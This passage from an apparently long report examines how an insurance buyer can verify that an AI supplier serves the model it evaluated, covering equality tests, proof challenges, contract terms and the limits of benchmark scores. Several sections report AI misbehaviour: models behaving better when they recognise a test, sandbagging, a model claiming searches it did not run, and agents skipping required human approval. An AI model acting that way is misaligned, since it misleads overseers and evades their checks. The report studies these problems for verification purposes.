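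Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the overall pattern of answers instead:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs were mainly fragments of Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted reference and ten from the served model, with both choosing words at random in the usual way.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, find the share of positions at which the two have the same token.
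4. Calculate the distance between the two groups, which is the average match within the reference answers, plus the average match within the served answers, minus twice the average match between the groups.
5. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate, to see how often chance alone gives a distance that large.

Suppose answers match at 60% of positions within each group but at only 44% between the groups. The distance is

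0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32

If both groups of answers came from the same model, answers from different groups would match about as often as answers from the same group, and the distance between the groups would be close to zero.

With 250 answers from each side and false alarms held to 5%, the test typically detected a model with rounded weights or a watermark (a hidden pattern in its choice of words) about 77% of the time. It was much weaker against the mildest rounding, from 32 bits per weight to 16. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always distinguished unrelated models, but it detected a swap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. The lower rate matters because a supplier looking for a cheaper substitute would probably pick one from the same family.

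Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a host offers a particular model) run by nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together. The test measures difference, so a flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a programming benchmark, the size of the measured difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

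Anyone can download Llama to use as the reference. The insurer has no copy of a closed model, but Gao and colleagues note that an earlier sample from the same interface can serve as the reference. The insurer could collect 250 answers when it signs the contract and another 250 every month. Comparing the samples would reveal a change, but not whether the first sample came from the evaluated model. A better reference would be a set of answers that the evaluator saved during its test and gave to the insurer.

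Monthly testing produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level, a supplier that changed nothing would fail at least one of twelve tests about 46% of the time. At the 1% level, the figure is about 11%. A first failure is therefore a reason to test again before accusing the supplier.

### What gets past the tests

Cai and colleagues tried the same method against a supplier that wants to avoid detection. On smaller models, it caught rounding less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the rounded copy. It did better on larger models until the supplier mixed in answers from the original model. When only 20% of the answers came from the rounded copy, the method did no better than chance.

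Benchmarks aren't much help in detecting rounded weights. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. An insurer might reasonably accept a difference that small if the price reflects it. A supplier can also recognise published benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The insurer's old claims would be harder for the supplier to recognise, so they make better prompts than text from Wikipedia.

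The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens give a stronger signal, but the tester needs a copy of the model to compare them with, and the supplier can stop providing the probabilities.

Tests from 2026 are better at finding partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one such test. When a supplier replaced 10% of its answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. However, the tester has to run the advertised model locally to calibrate the test, which rules out closed models.

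Buyers also can't easily tell what kind of change a test has detected. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests wrongly flagged honest hosts for substitution because of the hosts' own system instructions. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), the test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in randomness only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the advertised model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning changed. The paper treats that change as an honest adjustment, but an insurer that had paid for careful reasoning about disputed claims might disagree.

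### Audits of resellers

Some evidence of model substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the official service isn't available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to set questions with a database of known models. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers that most closely resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

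In four of the eleven cases, the test identified a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Saving money doesn't explain these cases, so either the test misidentified the model or the reseller had some other reason for the switch.

A buyer should worry more about the reverse problem, a service that passes the fingerprint test but performs badly. The test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model scored only about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. An insurer that checked only the fingerprint would have accepted such a service, but a test on the insurer's own old claims would probably have exposed the problem.

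These results don't apply to official channels or to documented ones such as Azure, because the study left them out. A large insurer is unlikely to buy from an unofficial reseller, but the small company that sells it a claims tool might. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares the reseller's model with the official service, so it works for closed models. The test detected all 155 substitutions it was tried on and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model hadn't been substituted, although with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. It can't detect a substitution by the original supplier, because the official service would change too.

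### A receipt with every answer

With the supplier's cooperation, the insurer can check individual answers. In Schnabl and colleagues' enclave scheme, every answer comes with a signed receipt tying it to the tested model's hash. The insurer's software could check each receipt automatically and refuse any recommendation without one. This would prevent the supplier from running the tested model for some claims and a cheaper one for the rest.

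Cai and colleagues lost only about 3% of throughput when they ran a small Llama model in an enclave handling 64 requests at once. They see adoption as the main obstacle, because suppliers would need particular hardware and buyers would need a trustworthy source for the hashes.

The receipt should also cover the system instructions and settings. Otherwise, an argument like the one over the election answers could happen even if every answer had a valid receipt.

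### Random demands for a proof

A supplier that doesn't use enclaves could instead prove that its model produced each answer. Proving every answer takes far more computation than serving it, but the insurer can ask for proofs of a random few. The supplier first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model. With each answer, it sends a commitment to its record of the computation, so it can't change the record after the insurer picks which answers to check.

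Suppose 1% of answers come from another model. Each random challenge has a 99% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance that 300 challenges all miss is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and the insurer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substituted answer. The number of challenges it needs depends on how often the supplier cheats:

| Share of answers from another model | Affected claims per 100,000 | Challenges for a 95% chance of catching one |
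|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

The number of answers a buyer needs to challenge hardly depends on the total, so the method suits heavy users. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, challenging 300 answers would cost about $19, compared with $6,400 for all 100,000. However, Solberg's system only suits models with public weights.

The 95% figure holds only if the supplier can't predict which answers the insurer will challenge. If the insurer challenged only refused claims, or sent its test claims from a separate account, the supplier could pass all 300 challenges by running the advertised model for those claims and a cheaper one for everything else. *VeriLLM* (2025) avoids this by drawing the random sample only after the commitments have been made. The insurer could do the same by collecting each day's answers and commitments, then choosing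 at random from all of that day's claims. It should count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise the supplier could hide answers from the cheaper model by claiming to have lost their records.

The calculation also assumes that a challenge always exposes a substituted answer. That is reasonable if the supplier serves the same whole-number version of the model that it uses in its proofs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets the supplier keep its ordinary floating-point model, which makes detection less certain. The supplier proves how far its recorded probabilities were from those of a full-precision reference model, and the auditor flags an answer if too many tokens are far off. Honest answers also differ slightly from the reference, so Guo and colleagues set a high threshold. They estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would fail at that threshold.

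At that threshold, challenges detected 42% to 99% of the answers from a smaller model, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from a copy rounded to 8 bits. If 1% of answers were swapped and challenges detected 42% of those, the insurer's 300 challenges would have about a 72% chance of catching at least one. If the swapped answers came from the rounded copy and challenges detected only 1.3% of them, the chance would be about 4%, and the insurer would need about 23,000 challenges to raise it to 95%.

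Guo and colleagues assume a larger operation, in which an auditor makes about 3,000 challenges a day and the supplier cheats on at least 10% of requests. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year couldn't make that many challenges, but an industry body acting for all of a supplier's customers could. The supplier's ordinary service would slow down by no more than about 1%, although each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The proofs in the experiments came from an Intel enclave rather than a zero-knowledge system, so the auditor would still have to trust a chip maker.

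Checking only part of each computation would reduce the work each challenge takes. In one set-up in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the verifier picks three of 161 pieces at random. A single false piece has a 1.9% chance of being picked, but a supplier that had run a different model would have falsified nearly all the pieces, so the verifier would very likely pick a false one.

### When the model changes every month

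If a supplier replaces its model every month, a yearly evaluation covers the served model for only one month of the year. The insurer therefore needs each new version tested, preferably before it handles any claims.

An assessment that has to be repeated for each model version must be short. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, by which time a supplier on a monthly schedule would have replaced its model at least twice. Long assessments make more sense for things that change slowly, such as how a supplier protects its weights. The insurer's 500-claim test is quick enough to repeat. Proving the 500 one-word recommendations with FlashProve would add about two hours on one H100 for each version, or roughly 24 hours a year with monthly releases.

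The insurer can also detect smaller changes by running the old and new versions on those same 500 claims and comparing the results claim by claim. From the totals alone, it can't tell whether a fall from 95% agreement with its staff to 93% is due to chance. But suppose the new version disagrees with the staff on 15 claims where the old one agreed, and agrees on 5 where the old one disagreed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 30 and 20, the fall would still be two points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. In either case, the insurer should read the claims whose results changed, since a few badly wrong payments could matter more than the average.

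The buyer should also compare each new version with the one it originally approved, because a model that loses half a point every month would probably pass every comparison with its predecessor and end the year six points worse.

A buyer can run a smaller test after a smaller change. If the supplier says it has only moved the model to new machines, applying Gao and colleagues' test to 250 answers may be enough. New system instructions or filters justify rerunning the 500 claims, because such changes can affect which claims the model recommends paying even when the weights are the same.

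### What to put in the contract

The insurer can do little of this unless the supplier announces its changes. Cai and colleagues suggest that suppliers disclose exact model versions, including any rounding, along with token probabilities and hardware attestations. An insurer could build on that with terms like these:

- The supplier names the version it will serve, gives hashes of its weights, system instructions and settings, and sends the insurer's claims to nothing else.
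- It gives 30 days' notice of any change and keeps the old version available during that time, so that the insurer can run both on the same claims. It can make urgent security fixes at once if it reports them the same day.
- It sends a receipt or commitment with every answer, keeps the records for 90 days, and answers each challenge within ten. A missing proof counts as a failed one.
- If a check fails, the insurer can stop using the model without penalty, and the supplier pays for reviewing the claims that may have been affected.

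The last term could be expensive for the supplier. One substituted answer among 300 challenges would suggest that a few hundred of the year's 100,000 claims had gone to the wrong model, without showing which ones. The insurer might have to review far more claims than that to find them.

A company selling a finished claims tool can promise these terms only if its own model supplier has promised them, so the insurer should ask to see that contract too. A large supplier may refuse most of the terms to a single customer. In that case, the insurer should still insist on the named version and the notice period, because without them it won't know when to test again. They are also probably the easiest terms for the supplier to grant.

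## What does a genuine evaluation result leave unknown?

If the supplier accepts every term and passes every check, the score is real and belongs to the model that handles the insurer's claims. The insurer still doesn't know how many claims that model will get wrong next month.

### What 500 prompts can rule out

If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that 500 random prompts expose no failure is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is therefore given by

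(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/500 = 0.6%

The shortcut of dividing three by the number of prompts works for any fairly long test without a failure:

| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations for each OpenAI model it tested and used another AI model to grade the replies. Checking 100,000 replies at two minutes each would take the insurer's staff more than 3,300 hours.

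When a test does find failures, the measured rate has a margin of error. For the compressed Llama model's 12 toxic answers in 500 (2.4%), the margin is

1.96 × √(0.024 × 0.976 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 2,000 prompts.

These figures assume the prompts are independent. If an evaluator took 50 garage estimates and reworded each one ten times, the model might fail on all ten versions of an estimate or on none. The test would then be closer to one with 50 prompts than one with 500, and a clean result might not rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

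They also assume that everyone agrees on what a failure is. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described how hard it is to get people to mark safety consistently. If a stricter marker had counted 20 of the 500 answers as toxic, the rate would have been 4%, which is outside the margin of error.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

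The margin of error covers only the random variation from drawing one set of prompts rather than another from the same source. Evaluators often choose difficult prompts on purpose, which helps them find faults but makes the results a poor estimate of how often those faults will occur.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared testing on OpenAI's difficult prompts with a simpler method. They randomly sampled real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about which tools the model had used. After the release, the same checker examined real conversations with the new model so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

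For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is close to chance. An insurer comparing two versions of a model by their scores on difficult prompts might therefore learn very little about which version will misbehave more often in its own work.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some misbehaviours are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better on most of the misbehaviours whose rates changed substantially. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser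 as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they may be able to fix. The same AI model checked for misbehaviour before and after release, so both figures would omit any kind of failure it consistently overlooks.

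None of this directly tests the insurer's case. The study left out business customers, API requests and conversations with attached files, and a motor claim is likely to involve all three. But the insurer could use the same method on a random sample of last month's claims, running them through the new version with the usual instructions and attachments and having staff check the results.

A buyer would need to repeat the evaluation even if the supplier changed nothing. For a typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions may explain some of that variation, but users also ask different things at different times, which can change the rate even when the model and its instructions stay the same.

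Outsiders without access to real traffic have to use a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with those in real ChatGPT use. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. A forecast made from ordinary chats is therefore unreliable for a buyer whose AI agent issues payments.

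*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the safety benchmarks it reviewed (68%) test the model with a single isolated message, which leaves out longer exchanges. It also found that scoring schemes rarely specify whether a difference in scores corresponds to a proportional difference in risk. If one model gives half as many unsafe answers as another on such a test, the insurer can't assume that it will cause half as much harm.

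### High index scores and real work

Benchmarks of ability have a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores. A buyer therefore could not infer from a top index score that a model could replace an employee, at least for this kind of work.

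In an earlier round with older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on the work tasks, although Astra was three points ahead on the index. Each model had one attempt, without human help, at each of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and data centre research, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. With so few tasks, one unlucky attempt can noticeably change an average, so the equal scores don't show that the two models are equally good at the work.

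The percentages are also easy to misread. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% is the share of items on a marking list that the model's work satisfied, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. A claims model could make the same kind of mistake if it read the garage's estimate and the policy correctly but treated a missing page as evidence of fraud. Its work would satisfy most items on a marking list, but the claimant would still be wrongly refused.

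Epoch's tasks are much closer to real work than most benchmarks are, but they are drawn from Epoch's own work, so the insurer can't tell from these results how well any of the models would handle motor claims.

Evidence from other fields is similar. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful. The 28 cases were selected, so they can't show how common such failures are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models that did well on benchmarks gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Even a very safe model would probably give a few bad answers in that many interactions, so the insurer would want to know the rate before drawing a conclusion.

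### True scores that mislead

A supplier can also mislead a buyer using only true scores, and a cryptographic proof wouldn't reveal it.

A supplier can raise a benchmark score by training the model for the test, which Hong and colleagues compare to a school teaching students to pass the SAT. Suppose a model would normally answer 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. It will score about 84%, and the four extra points won't help with any real claim. Training on thousands of similar questions could also raise the score by more than it improves the model's other work, and a search of the training data for the test questions would find nothing.

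A supplier can also choose which results to publish. Suppose it runs ten equally difficult benchmarks of 500 questions each, and the model's true accuracy on all of them is 90%. By chance alone, the best of the ten scores will average about 92%. If the supplier publishes only that score, the proof will be valid, but the insurer will expect about a fifth fewer errors than the model makes. A buyer can ask how many other tests the supplier ran, but it is safer if the supplier lists the tests before running them and then reports all the results. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they registered three predictions in advance, including that their method would beat the assumption of no change, and reported that the data didn't support that one.

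Averages can hide bad results for a small group, a problem that *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* calls "distributional concealment". Suppose 25 of the insurer's 500 old claims came from people who wrote in a second language:

| Claims | Number | Model agrees with staff | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second language | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| All others | 475 | 461 | 97% |
| Total | 500 | 475 | 95% |

The overall result looks fine, but the model gets nearly half of the small group's claims wrong. Even after splitting the results by group, the insurer would know only that the model's true accuracy for that group was between about 35% and 76%. It should therefore decide in advance which groups matter and include more claims from each in the test.

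An accuracy figure also leaves out consistency. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that safety evaluations should also report how consistently a system responds, along with its reasoning and sources. A model that agrees with the staff on 95% of 500 claims might disagree on the same 25 every time or on a different 25 each time. In the second case, two people with identical claims could get different decisions, which the insurer would find hard to defend.

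An agent can reach a correct result by a bad method. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that agents might bypass security policies or ignore a requirement to get a user's confirmation. If an agent paid the right amount on a claim without waiting for an employee's approval, a test that checked only the amount would count it as a success. The insurer would have to read the agent's logs to find out that it had skipped the approval.

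The benchmark itself may also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in its latest batch and rated one as verified and three as flawed. Epoch didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary test records as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. They relied mostly on the format, such as exam-style questions.

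That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked, not whether it noticed on its own. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for mentions of being evaluated. They found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deceiving users or cheating on a task. They also found them in 0.018% of real conversations, but in none of the ability tests. A score for reading garage estimates is therefore probably less distorted than a score for honesty.

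OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The effect could be large. Suppose a model misleads users in 2% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The evaluator will measure 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate, and running more prompts won't correct the error.

Replayed conversations largely avoided the problem. The rates on all three of the study's measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The insurer can get a similar benefit by sending its test claims through its normal software, in the same format as live claims and mixed in with them.

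The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Schnabl and colleagues list it among the ways an AI audit can fail the public, and Sheahan and Carroll cite 2024 research showing that language models can do it. Sandbagging is less of a concern in tests of accuracy on claims, where both the supplier and the buyer want a high score, than in tests of dangerous abilities. A model that scores badly at forging medical reports may be unable to forge them or may be holding back. Fine-tuning, if the supplier allows it, can help an evaluator find out which.

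### Do scores predict incidents?

No published study appears to link a model's evaluation scores to later incidents at the companies using it. Williams and colleagues come closest, but they forecast how often a model misbehaves in ChatGPT and don't track what happened to a business or its customers afterwards.

American regulators publish recalls of medical devices, which provide some indirect evidence. Lee, Kramer and colleagues studied 950 devices that use AI in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and found that 60 had at least one recall. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7).

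A later study found weaker evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. Much of that difference disappeared when they accounted for device type and user-reported problems. For a typical device, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around these estimates overlapped heavily.

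Both studies covered only whether the maker had reported a test, not how well the device scored. Careful makers may both run more tests and build better devices, so testing itself may not explain the results. The results give an insurer some reason to prefer a supplier that tests its product on real cases, but no reason to prefer a score of 94% to one of 91%.

Security audits have much the same weakness. An auditor can confirm that 24 of 25 new employees took a training course without showing that the course prevents breaches, just as a proof can confirm that a model answered 450 of 500 questions correctly without showing that performance on those questions predicts wrongful refusals. The evidence for evaluation scores is arguably weaker, since researchers have at least compared security ratings and hospital standards with later breaches. But a test on the insurer's own claims measures the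 behaviour the insurer cares about, while an audit mostly examines precautions. Predicting errors on next month's claims from errors on last month's therefore takes fewer assumptions than predicting breaches from an audit.

### What verification still adds

A defender of verified evaluations could accept these limits and still argue that a real score is better than one the supplier may have invented. Verification removes false reporting, so a buyer and a supplier can argue about whether the test was relevant instead of whether it took place. It also catches honest mistakes, such as attaching one model's results to another.

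Verified scores could also help researchers learn which tests predict harm. To compare scores with incidents, they need to know which model was running when each incident happened. If a supplier changes its model every month without telling anyone, researchers can't match a failure in June to a test from January. A receipt that identifies the model and its score would let them do so. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car accident, after which the operator could show in court that the model driving at the time had been audited. They add that users could take the same receipts to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

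This is a good reason to keep the receipts, but only if somebody also collects the incidents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* observes that people who deploy an agent tend to take a good benchmark score as a sign that it is ready for real use. The risk in the meantime is that a signature or proof attached to the score could easily strengthen that impression.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 2% of buyers using high-scoring models have a serious incident each year, compared with 4% of buyers using low-scoring ones. Researchers would need about 1,100 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year's data. A single insurer probably couldn't assemble that many, but a large broker might. Marsh McLennan included 12,000 organisations when it compared security ratings with cyber insurance claims.
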